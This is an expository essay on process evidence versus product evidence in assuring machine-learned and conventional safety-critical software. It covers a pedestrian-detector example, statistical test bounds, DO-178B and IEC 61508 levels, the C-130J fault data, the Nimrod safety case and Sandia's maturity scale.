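# Process evidence and product evidence as grounds for trusting machine-learned components

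## Two kinds of evidence about a trained model

Process evidence and product evidence are two kinds of reason for trusting something that engineers have built. Process evidence shows which development and checking activities people carried out, including who did them and how thoroughly. Product evidence shows how the finished thing behaves, and it comes from tests, analysis, mathematical proof or use. For a bridge, the welders' certificates are process evidence, and measurements of how much it sags under loaded trucks are product evidence. Safety engineers have long disagreed about how far a record of careful work can substitute for a demonstration of good results. Machine learning has reopened the question because a trained model's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

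In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe process assurance as confidence in the rigour of the process a team followed, and product assurance as confidence in the behaviour of the software itself. They see a "large inductive gap" between a rigorous process and a low failure rate, since good tools and methods do not necessarily make failures rare. The choice between the two also arises in practice. In *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) ask whether the argument for a complex critical system should follow a technical understanding of how the design controls risk, or compliance with a published standard.

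### Terms and a running example

A pedestrian detector in a car's emergency-braking system takes in camera images and outputs boxes around pedestrians. Its developers collected labelled images and ran an algorithm that adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs mostly matched the labels. Nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The detector is an example of a *learned component*, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data.

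*Correct behaviour* means meeting stated requirements, at the required rate, under the conditions of intended use. Stating the requirements is harder than it looks. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes the instruction "detect a pedestrian in the road" and lists what it leaves open: what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton then writes the goal as a probability:

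P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

Here A is a set of assumptions about the *operating conditions*, the situations in which the component has to work. G is what the component guarantees in those situations, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that it meets the guarantee. For the running example, suppose A covers pedestrians on city streets, by day or night, within 50 metres and at least half visible. G requires the detector to report the pedestrian, and AC is 0.999, or at most one miss in 1,000 encounters.

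The rate is there because nobody expects a detector to be perfect. The standard for conventional software is stricter. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats a program as correct when it never violates its system requirements. A component can be correct in either sense without being safe. If the requirement covers 50 metres and the car needs 70 metres to stop, the detector can meet the requirement and the car can still hit someone.

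Two more terms describe ways of presenting evidence. A *maturity score* is a graded rating of how thorough a development or assessment effort was, such as four out of five for data management. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the property is safety. Rushby gives it three elements: a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three elements to AI. An assurance case can draw on both kinds of evidence. Even when every claim in the document has support, a reader still has to examine what that support is.

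### A dozen documents, sorted

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the life of a learned component into four stages. In data management, engineers produce the labelled images and split them into separate sets for training and checking. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures training error, and train the model to reduce that error. In model verification, they check whether the trained model meets its requirements on new inputs. They estimate its performance using a *held-out test set*, which is labelled data kept out of training. In model deployment, they put the detector into the car and monitor it there. Each stage produces documents, and a reviewer of the pedestrian detector might receive these twelve.

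| Document | Process evidence in it | Product evidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection plan | Roads, seasons and hours the team meant to cover | None |
| Data review minutes | Who inspected the images, and how many | None |
| Labelling instructions and staff records | How annotators marked pedestrians, and their training for it | None |
| Training log | Settings, dates, software versions | Error on the training images, a poor guide to new ones |
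| Configuration record | Which data and code produced the installed version | None |
| Maturity assessment | How thorough an assessor judged the work to be | None |
| Test plan | Intended tests and pass marks | None |
| Test report | Who ran which tests, on which version | Misses and false alarms |
| Robustness proof | Who checked the proof, and with what tool | Outputs that provably stay the same under defined small changes to an image |
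| Simulation results | How the team built the simulated scenes | Behaviour in those scenes |
| Error analysis | How analysts picked failures to study | Kinds of pedestrian that the detector misses |
| Field record | How completely drivers and fleets report misses | Misses on real roads |

Every document in the table that contains product evidence also contains evidence about how somebody obtained it. The test report is the clearest example. Suppose that an independent team ran 3,000 held-out images through version 2.1 of the detector, which missed two pedestrians. The fact that the team ran the images is process evidence, and the detector's two misses are product evidence. A progress summary with the entry "testing 100% complete" includes only the process evidence, and the entry would still be true if the detector had missed two hundred pedestrians.

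Habli and colleagues use process arguments as reasons to believe product evidence. Before trusting a test result, they say, a reader needs to know whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated, ran and analysed the test cases systematically, and whether each requirement traces to a test. They apply the same standard to mathematical proof, because engineers make mistakes in proofs as they do in code, and because the mathematical model may not match the running software.

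*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) follows a similar plan for learned components. Verification results support the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and engineers attach separate arguments about the data and the learning process at marked points to add confidence. One practical reason for the separation is that, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues found, mixing direct arguments about the product with confidence-raising ones tends to make the combined argument large and unwieldy.

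Measured behaviour has had a modest place in published work on safety evidence. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair et al., 2014) covers 218 studies and counts how many mention each of 49 types of evidence. Functional test results appeared in 18 studies, the same number as records of activities. The most common kind of test result, in 36 studies, was structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised and so is largely evidence of thorough testing. The most common type of evidence overall, in 111 studies, was specifications of what causes hazards. These fit neither column of the table because they help engineers decide what to require of the component, before anyone checks whether it complies. Counts of mentions are a rough guide, and certifiers may weigh evidence quite differently from researchers.

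### Why training weakens the link

In conventional software, a record of careful review is some evidence that the program is correct, because careful reading of the code catches errors. Rushby describes the usual pattern for safety-critical code, in which the team turns requirements into specifications and specifications into executable code, and gathers evidence that each level is consistent with the one above. If the brakes must engage when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, a reviewer can find the line that compares the two distances and check that the inequality points the right way. The reviewer can also start from any line and ask which requirement it serves.

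The pedestrian detector has no such line. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to "pedestrian" or "50 metres" on its own. Burton writes that the training data take the place of a detailed specification, and Ashmore and colleagues likewise write that the data encode the requirements. Lee and colleagues add that developers of generative and frontier models discover capabilities after training rather than defining them beforehand.

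A diligent team can still check the images, the labels, the training code and the loss function. Burton notes that established methods for finding errors such as division by zero still apply to the software that trains and runs the model, but are poorly suited to performance limitations in the model itself, such as those caused by missing training data. Training lowers error on the training images, which is not the same as producing the behaviour the team wants. A team could verify every label on 200,000 images, removing one cause of failure, and still end up with a detector that misses people pushing bicycles at dusk because the set held few such people.

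How a model was developed still has some bearing on how it behaves. Bad labels make worse detectors, and a reviewer who learns that nobody checked the labels has reason to worry. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, go further and propose to assure learned components as the car-safety standard ISO 26262 assures other software, by matching the rigour of development to the safety level of the requirement. Whether that is enough depends on how strongly rigorous development correlates with correct behaviour.

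### How far each kind of evidence should move a reviewer

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Rushby discusses it as one way to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim in an assurance case. It enters through Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

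In this example with invented figures, a reviewer starts at even odds that a model is adequate, meaning that it meets its requirement. The model then gets a high process score, which may have taken months of work. Suppose that assessors give high scores to 90% of adequate models and 60% of inadequate ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the reviewer's confidence rises only from 50% to 60%.

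The result depends heavily on how many inadequate models get high scores. If the share were 5% instead of 60%, the ratio would be 18 and the reviewer's confidence would reach about 95%. So process evidence can be strong, but a developer would have to show that inadequate models seldom get high scores. This requires a collection of models whose scores and true failure rates are both known.

Now give the reviewer 300 test cases without a failure instead of the score. If each case is an independent trial, a model with failure rate p passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let an adequate model fail once in 1,000 cases and an inadequate one once in 50. The probabilities of a clean run are

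0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0023

and the ratio is near 318. Even odds become 318 to 1, or 99.7%. Nobody had to guess how assessors behave to get this figure, because it follows from the two failure rates and the assumption of independence.

The choice of those two rates favors testing. If the inadequate model fails once in 500 cases, it has a 55% chance of a clean run, and the ratio drops to about 1.35, less than the ratio from the invented process score. Three hundred tests can therefore distinguish a good model from a bad one very well, but hardly from a mediocre one.

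### What a clean test run can establish

A reviewer who does not want to pick two failure rates in advance can ask a different question: how high could the failure rate be, given that n trials produced no failure? The usual answer is the largest p for which a clean run would still have had a 5% chance of happening. Setting the probability of a clean run to 0.05 gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

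After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. The limit is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They had seen colleagues claim zero mortality for operations.

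For the pedestrian detector, 300 clean cases give an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. The requirement is 1 in 1,000, so the team needs about 3,000 clean cases to support it at this level of confidence. This is consistent with the 99.7% above because the earlier calculation allowed only two possible failure rates, which 300 cases are plenty to tell apart, while the upper limit allows for every rate in between.

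For rarer failures, the testing needed to establish the bound quickly becomes impractical. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering.com article, reports a finding from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the same number. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

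The bound also leaves out everything the reviewer knew before testing began. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian estimate that starts from the available information, and warn that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when used in later calculations. Process evidence can then enter the estimate as part of that starting information. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, agrees that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that support some confidence before it drives, but points out that confidence after a period of safe operation then depends heavily on that earlier confidence. If the earlier confidence came from a process score with an unknown likelihood ratio, a safe driving record does not correct that weakness.

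Rushby has a formula that shows how much prior confidence can do for conventional software. Let q be the probability that a program has no faults at all, and p its failure rate if it has some. The chance that it survives n independent demands is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The term with the exponent shrinks as n grows, but q does not. Confidence that a program is free of faults therefore applies to any number of future demands, including far more than anyone could test. If a miss counts as a failure, q is zero for a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and only the shrinking term remains.

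The test ratio and the 3/n bound both assume that the test cases come from the operating conditions in their real proportions. Burton warns that nobody can fully characterise those proportions for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one man crossing one street are closer to a single trial than to 300. The detector must not have been trained on any of the test cases, and its failure rate must stay the same after testing, which requires that neither the model nor its use changes. Strigini grants that this last assumption is normally false, but still finds the calculation useful for exposing claims that would fail even under the best conditions.

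Finally, testing needs a correct way to decide whether each case passed. Engineers call this the test oracle, and for the detector it is the set of labels on the test images. In Rushby's illustrative probabilities, with a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and an incorrect system passes 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 20. With a bad oracle, a correct system passes 50% of the time and an incorrect system 30%, so the ratio falls to about 1.7. The pass mark in the test report looks the same either way, so to know which ratio applies, a reviewer has to find out who labelled the test images and who checked the labels.

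## Conventional safety software: grading the rigour of development

Long before machine learning reached safety-critical products, certifiers of conventional software usually asked for more process evidence where a failure would do more harm. Two standards, IEC 61508 and DO-178, set this pattern. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant, and several industries have derived their own versions from it. DO-178 covers the software in civil aircraft. Its revision B was published in 1992 and revision C in 2011.

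### From the severity of a failure to a list of tasks

Engineers who follow DO-178B first work out how a piece of software's failure would affect the aircraft. This determines the *software level*, which sets how rigorous the development must be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, preventing continued safe flight and landing. Level E is for software whose failure would affect neither the aircraft's capabilities nor the pilots' workload. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. Rushby counts 66 for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Many objectives concern reviews, tests and documents, and people outside the development team have to do the checking for some of them.

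Level A differs from Level B mainly in how thoroughly testers exercise the code. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the car is moving", testers need three cases. In one, both conditions are true and the car brakes. In each of the other two, a different condition is false and the car does not brake.

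IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers assign each safety function a level according to how much it has to reduce risk, and each level has a band of tolerable failure rates. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. A higher level also calls for stricter development methods.

Neither DO-178B nor IEC 61508 supports the conclusion that software developed to SIL 4 has a demonstrated failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. According to DO-178B, meeting the objectives for a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the numbers in IEC 61508 apply to whole safety functions, which need hardware, and to random failures, such as those caused by worn-out parts. IEC 61508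 classes software failures as systematic, because a design fault causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur.

### Why testing could not do the job

The usual aviation target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight-hours. Thomas (2017) repeats Rushby's derivation of this figure in a public lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 possible failures. If none of them is to happen during the life of the type, each has to be rarer than once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours.

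Habli and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing software to this rate would take 114,155 years, the time one machine needs to run for a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would not give the usual levels of confidence. The 3/n bound gives 95% confidence. For 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the test would need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need 525 years, and any failure or change to the software would normally restart the count.

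The targets in IEC 61508 are less extreme but still out of reach. Ladkin gives the failure-free hours that would support the upper limit of each band, and dividing by 8,760 converts them to years.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 525 years |
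| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 460 million | 52,500 years |

Testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, according to Habli and colleagues. That is enough for some systems. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, which Thomas considers feasible.

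Some engineers doubt that the calculation applies to software at all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program with a 16-bit counter that works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A tester who saw only the clean runs would have had great confidence in a program that was certain to fail. Thomas disagrees, arguing that failures are random in the relevant sense because a program's inputs arrive at random. Ladkin finds that the mathematics suits software that returns to a known state after every demand, as some reactor protection systems do, but hardly suits an operating system. Nobody in this dispute thinks that testing can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours before the software enters service.

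Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. In the passages that Daniels and Tudor quote, they argued that even if the best design practices produced such dependable software, nobody would know until it had been used a great deal. They observed that civil aviation had instead judged software good enough on other grounds, and they thought this "falls far short of providing the assurance needed".

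### McDermid's challenge

Prescribing methods instead of a measured failure rate makes sense if stricter methods lead to rarer failures. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid, a software engineer at the University of York, questioned the principles behind the standards and asked whether risk really varies with level. Habli and colleagues report that McDermid found the evidence did not support the belief that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid did not regard this assessment as conclusive, but wrote that "at minimum the assumption seems questionable". A year earlier, Felix Redmill had made the related point that the methods IEC 61508 lists for each level came from value judgements.

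The claim that evidence was missing is weaker than a claim that the levels make no difference. There are good reasons for the gap. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, mention that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and that the required failure rates are extremely low. Thomas adds that neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten, yet no one can show by testing that software reaches even SIL 1. It is therefore unclear how anyone could know that the extra methods at higher levels reduce failures by factors of 10, 100 or 1,000.

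Like the invented process score, a Level A certificate is strong evidence only if inadequate software seldom earns one. To find out how often it does, researchers would have to measure failure rates, and they would face the same statistical difficulty as the developers.

### The C-130J data

Faults are easier to count than failures because analysts can find them by examining the code. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence company, published fault counts in CrossTalk (2003), a US military software journal. The counts came from static analysis, which examines code without running it. It can reveal, for example, that a program reads a variable before giving it a value. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included software for flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes.

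The analysts recorded anomalies per thousand lines of code. Ada programs averaged 25. Averages for C ranged from 26 to 167, and the worst C program had 500. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada intended for formal checking, averaged 4. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. German found "no discernible difference" between Level A and Level B code. German took this as a reason to add static analysis to testing, since even the extra testing at Level A had not removed the anomalies. The article does not give anomaly counts by level or the number of programs at each level.

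Amey (2004), an employee of Praxis Critical Systems, the company that made SPARK, linked German's article to the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft and described the code as already cleared to Level A or B when it was analysed. The company's brochure, *SPARK*, also places the analysis after certification. It reports significant safety-critical errors in Level A code and no statistically significant difference in error rate between the two levels. If that is right, the data are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the distinction between A and B.

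Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, disputes it. Daniels led one of the analysis teams in about 1996 and recalls that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. Daniels personally analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before, the certification representative rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement. The anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

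The sources conflict on timing, and neither is ideal, because Praxis had a product to sell and Daniels was writing more than 20 years after the work. The fault rates fit Daniels's account better. Slides by Adelard, a safety consultancy, quote McDermid and Kelly's view that about one fault per thousand lines is world class. An average of 25 or more would be surprisingly bad for finished flight software, but unremarkable for unfinished code if spelling mistakes count as faults.

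Even with perfect timing, the comparison would reveal little about software levels in general. Levels A and B share 65 objectives, so comparing them mostly measures the effect of one additional kind of test coverage. Comparing A with D would have been more informative, but the analysts left out the lower levels because of the cost. Programs at different levels may also have had different suppliers or languages. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ellims (2019) raises this problem for languages, since SPARK may be better than C or the people writing in it may have been better programmers.

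Thomas's lecture had cited what appears to be the same evaluation as evidence against the standards, but in the 2019 exchange he told Daniels that the article "certainly misled me". McDermid's question remains open, because the C-130J data do not show whether the levels reduce faults.

### Narrowing the inductive gap

The step from "the team met every Level A objective" to "the software will fail less than once in a billion hours" is inductive rather than deductive, because the premise makes the conclusion more probable but does not guarantee it. Habli and colleagues consider it a very large step because the premise and conclusion involve different kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes chance in the world, while a development record affects how confident people can be in what they know. When a developer offers compliance in place of a failure rate, someone has to justify why this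 confidence is high enough for the rate the system needs.

A systems engineer gives the software team a failure rate to achieve, but the team can report only that it followed the process for the corresponding level. Habli and colleagues think this may comfort regulators but has little relevance to the safety of the whole system.

Ladkin gives an example of how a sincere account of development can mislead. The developers of a moderately critical program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. It did not need location data, and they had explicitly tried to avoid this dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

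To narrow the gap, Habli and colleagues propose starting from the behaviour that safety requires and asking what evidence would support it. In their worked example, an air-to-air missile must not launch prematurely, with a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The design has two interlock components implemented in different ways, which can reduce the failure rate itself, so the first step of the argument is still about the rate.

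At the next step, the argument shifts to confidence. Each component has to do its job, and the evidence for that is testing and a mathematical analysis of its possible states. This evidence gives people more reason to believe that the component works, but it doesn't make the component fail less often. Habli and colleagues want this shift to be visible so that a reviewer can ask whether the confidence matches the remaining requirement.

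The design strategy relies on the two components not failing together. If a premature launch required both to fail, and each failed independently once in 10,000 times, the probability of both failing would be 10⁻⁸. But independence is hard to achieve. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate people wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected.

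In the missile argument, process evidence supports the individual items of product evidence. For the test results, the developers have to show that the testers were competent and independent, and that the tests covered every safety requirement and ran on the final code and the target hardware. The mathematical analysis needs its own supporting argument. Without such support, even favourable results are doubtful, because an incompetent team, an unreliable tool or a flawed method could have produced them. Weaver and colleagues make the same division, calling evidence that the software meets its goal "direct" and evidence that the direct evidence is sound "backing". They give direct evidence the greatest weight.

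Under a prescriptive standard, the level sets the required activities, whereas Habli and colleagues propose that a team put more effort into producing and checking an item of evidence when more of the safety argument depends on it. Their approach does not turn confidence into a failure rate, and they accept that judging whether an argument is sufficient will always be subjective.

### The record of certified aircraft software

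The best evidence for the software levels is the safety record of certified aircraft. Daniels and Tudor report that, after nearly 30 years of DO-178B and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a failure of software developed to that standard to implement its requirements.

The qualification about requirements matters because software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. The flight-control software in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 was correct in Rushby's sense, because it did what its requirements specified. But those requirements caused it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed, which contributed to both crashes. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the weak link and that the industry should concentrate on improving them.

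A good record can support the certification system as a whole without showing which parts of it are responsible. Every airliner also has experienced suppliers, flight tests, trained pilots and backup systems, and there is no comparison fleet with uncertified software. The record also cannot confirm the target rate. Rushby mentions that the Airbus A320 family had made 62 million flights by 2015. Even if none had suffered a software failure and the software had never changed, the 3/n bound would only put the rate below about one in 20 million flights. Thomas wonders whether the targets are stricter than necessary, or whether the conditions that trigger most of the remaining faults have not yet occurred.

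Rushby considers current practice "undeniably effective" but says that nobody really knows why. One possible reason is that the guidelines contain a sound argument that their committees never wrote down. Some of the DO-178C objectives for reviewing high-level requirements are to check that the software requirements include everything the system needs and nothing else. Rushby suggests that some of the other five, such as checking that the requirements are verifiable, add confidence that engineers can do the first checks properly. So at least part of the list forms a coherent argument about the product. The committees also challenged the guidelines intensely, which may never happen to an individual developer's argument.

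Rushby's other explanation combines process evidence with experience. In the formula from the previous section, q is the probability that a program has no faults. Rushby calculates that if careful development justifies a q above 0.9, a number of failure-free flights can support a prediction about roughly ten times as many. A thousand such test flights could then support a prediction about the first 10,000 flights in service, those could support one about the next 100,000, and so on as the fleet grows. Certifiers therefore don't need evidence for the aircraft's entire lifetime at the start.

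Limited testing and a careful process could plausibly justify certification together in this way, but the argument depends on q, which has to come from the development record. A regulator who believes that Level A work makes faultless software 99% likely can reason this way, but the calculation does not show that the belief is true, so McDermid's question remains open.

### When the argument itself is wrong

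Developers can use an assurance case to write down the reasoning that the guidelines leave implicit. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013) compared the reasoning behind the two approaches by developing an assurance case for the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system, then working through how prescriptive guidelines would provide assurance for the same system. They see a role for both, and conclude that an explicit argument helps explain how the evidence supports safety even when a developer follows a prescriptive standard. They did not measure which approach produces safer software.

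Rushby worries most that a custom-made assurance case may have few readers besides its developers and the regulator. People tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe, and a small group with a shared interest in finishing may not look very hard for mistakes.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, but it missed the design flaws behind the fire. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. The flaws had been in the aircraft for decades, and preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find them.

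Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had presented the work as complete while leaving about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Those years of flying were product evidence, but they could not rule out a rare fire.

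## Maturity scores for simulations and machine-learning pipelines

A maturity score rates the work done so far and can rise as a project goes on, whereas a software level is a target for rigour. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, published a maturity scale for computer simulations in 2007. A team at Google published one for machine-learning systems in 2017. On both scales, a team earns credit for measuring a model's errors and mostly keeps that credit even if the errors are large.

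### Sandia's scale for simulations

Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) is for simulations that solve equations of physics, such as a calculation of how heat spreads through a weapon in a fire. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano describe first trying several earlier scales and finding the ratings hard to interpret. One validation scale ran from a program that could compute its first step of simulated time to a model with negligible uncertainty, so its lowest marks were for getting something to work and its top mark was for a good result. They asked whether such scales rated the quality of the process or the quality of the results, and decided that theirs would rate the process.

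The PCMM has six elements:

- Geometry: how much detail of the real object the model includes.
- Physics: how far the model rests on physical laws rather than on formulas fitted to data.
- Code verification: checks that the software solves its equations correctly.
- Solution verification: estimates of numerical error, which arises because a computer divides space and time into finite steps, and checks for human mistakes.
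- Validation: comparisons of the model's predictions with experiments.
- Uncertainty quantification: study of how uncertain inputs and assumptions affect the predictions.

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the team relied on personal judgement, and level 3 means formal assessment with independent review. Assessors can also give fractional levels, such as 1.5 for a team that has done half of what level 2 requires.

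In the worked example, a project scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the list. Its physics is fairly good, but nobody has formally estimated the numerical error or studied the uncertainties. The project's managers then set the levels they need, [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The project falls short on four elements, including uncertainty, where it is three levels below the target. If it later met all six targets, the managers would know the team had done as much work as they asked for, but they would still have to find out whether the predictions were accurate enough.

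### Maturity and adequacy

A simulation is *adequate* if its accuracy meets the requirement for its intended use. Adequacy is correct behaviour applied to predictions. Oberkampf and colleagues divide the assessment of adequacy into three steps. Engineers measure how far the predictions differ from experiments, estimate how large the error could be under the conditions of intended use, and decide whether an error of that size is acceptable. When the US Department of Defense calls a model "validated", it means that all three steps are complete. Oberkampf and colleagues report that, in their experience, this broad meaning often caused misunderstandings between the people presenting results and the people using them. The PCMM covers the first two steps but not the decision.

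They concede that the decision may matter most, but exclude it from the score for two reasons. First, the project's managers and designers must judge whether an accuracy is good enough, and their judgment does not describe the simulation. An error of 30 °C might be harmless in a part with a margin of 200 °C but unacceptable in one with a margin of 20 °C. Second, accuracy requirements keep changing with the budget, the design and the decision-maker's tolerance for risk, so a score that included them could drop even though nobody had changed the model.

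Separating maturity from adequacy also protects the assessors' objectivity, since they can record what the team did without regard to the score the project needs. Of the four rating methods the authors compared, only NASA's kept adequacy out of the scale, which they considered a major step forward. They expected some users to prefer a scale that implied adequacy, because it would seem to make decisions easier.

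Oberkampf and colleagues had observed that people commonly misread a rising score as meaning that the predictions had become more accurate. To illustrate the mistake, they imagine that the team in the worked example runs its simulation many times with different weld strengths and finds that weld strength has a large effect. The uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1 because the decision-maker now knows about an uncertainty that had been hidden, but the predictions are no more accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues still expect accuracy to improve with the scores in most cases, though not one-to-one.

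The designers name no project where someone made a decision based on this misreading, so the evidence is their own experience. The scale's layout may have encouraged the mistake, because its column headings pair each level with a use, from early scoping studies at level 0 to certification at level 3. A reader who saw only the table could easily conclude that a level 3 simulation was good enough to certify a weapon.

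Sandia's staff have tried repeatedly to prevent such readings. Pilch (2006), in *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability*, had already described the aim as measuring the maturity of evidence, "not adequacy of results". Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, shortened the heading "Maturity Level" to "Level" because the original implied a grading system. They wrote that the goal had never really been to "grade" simulations, and that unclear writing had obscured this. In a training course, Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) told engineers that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". People evidently still treated the levels as grades, which is a less specific mistake than treating them as measurements of accuracy.

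### Sorting the 24 cells

Six elements at four levels make 24 cells, each with short descriptors. The table below condenses these descriptors and sorts them into three types: "activity" for work somebody has to do, "content" for what the model has to include, and "result" for something the work has to find.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Content: little or no detail | Content: major components | Content: some minor components too. Activity: some peer review | Content: every component as built. Activity: independent review |
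| Physics | Content: unknown or purely fitted formulas | Content: some physical laws, adjusted to data from related systems | Content: physical laws for all important processes, with much adjustment. Activity: some peer review | Content: physical laws throughout, with little adjustment. Activity: independent review |
| Code verification | Activity: minimal testing | Activity: routine tests, some comparisons with known solutions | Activity: accuracy tests of some algorithms and features, some peer review | Activity: accuracy tests of all important algorithms and features, independent review |
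| Solution verification | Result: numerical error unknown or large | Activity: rough estimate of numerical error, analysts' check of their own inputs and outputs | Result: small numerical error in some outputs. Activity: independent check of inputs and outputs, some peer review | Result: small numerical error in all important outputs. Activity: independent repetition of key simulations, independent review |
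| Validation | Activity: few or no comparisons with experiments | Activity: measurement of error in outputs not directly relevant to the use | Activity: measurement of error in some key outputs, some peer review | Activity: measurement of error in all important outputs under relevant conditions, independent review |
| Uncertainty quantification | Activity: none | Activity: informal study of uncertain inputs | Activity: separate treatment of chance and ignorance, numerical study of most inputs, some peer review | Activity: comprehensive study, independent review. Result: small numerical error in the study's own calculations |

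Only three cells require a favourable result: levels 2 and 3 of solution verification and level 3 of uncertainty quantification. In all three, that result is a small numerical error. No cell requires the predictions to agree with experiments to any stated degree, and Oberkampf and colleagues confirm that a higher validation level does not require closer agreement.

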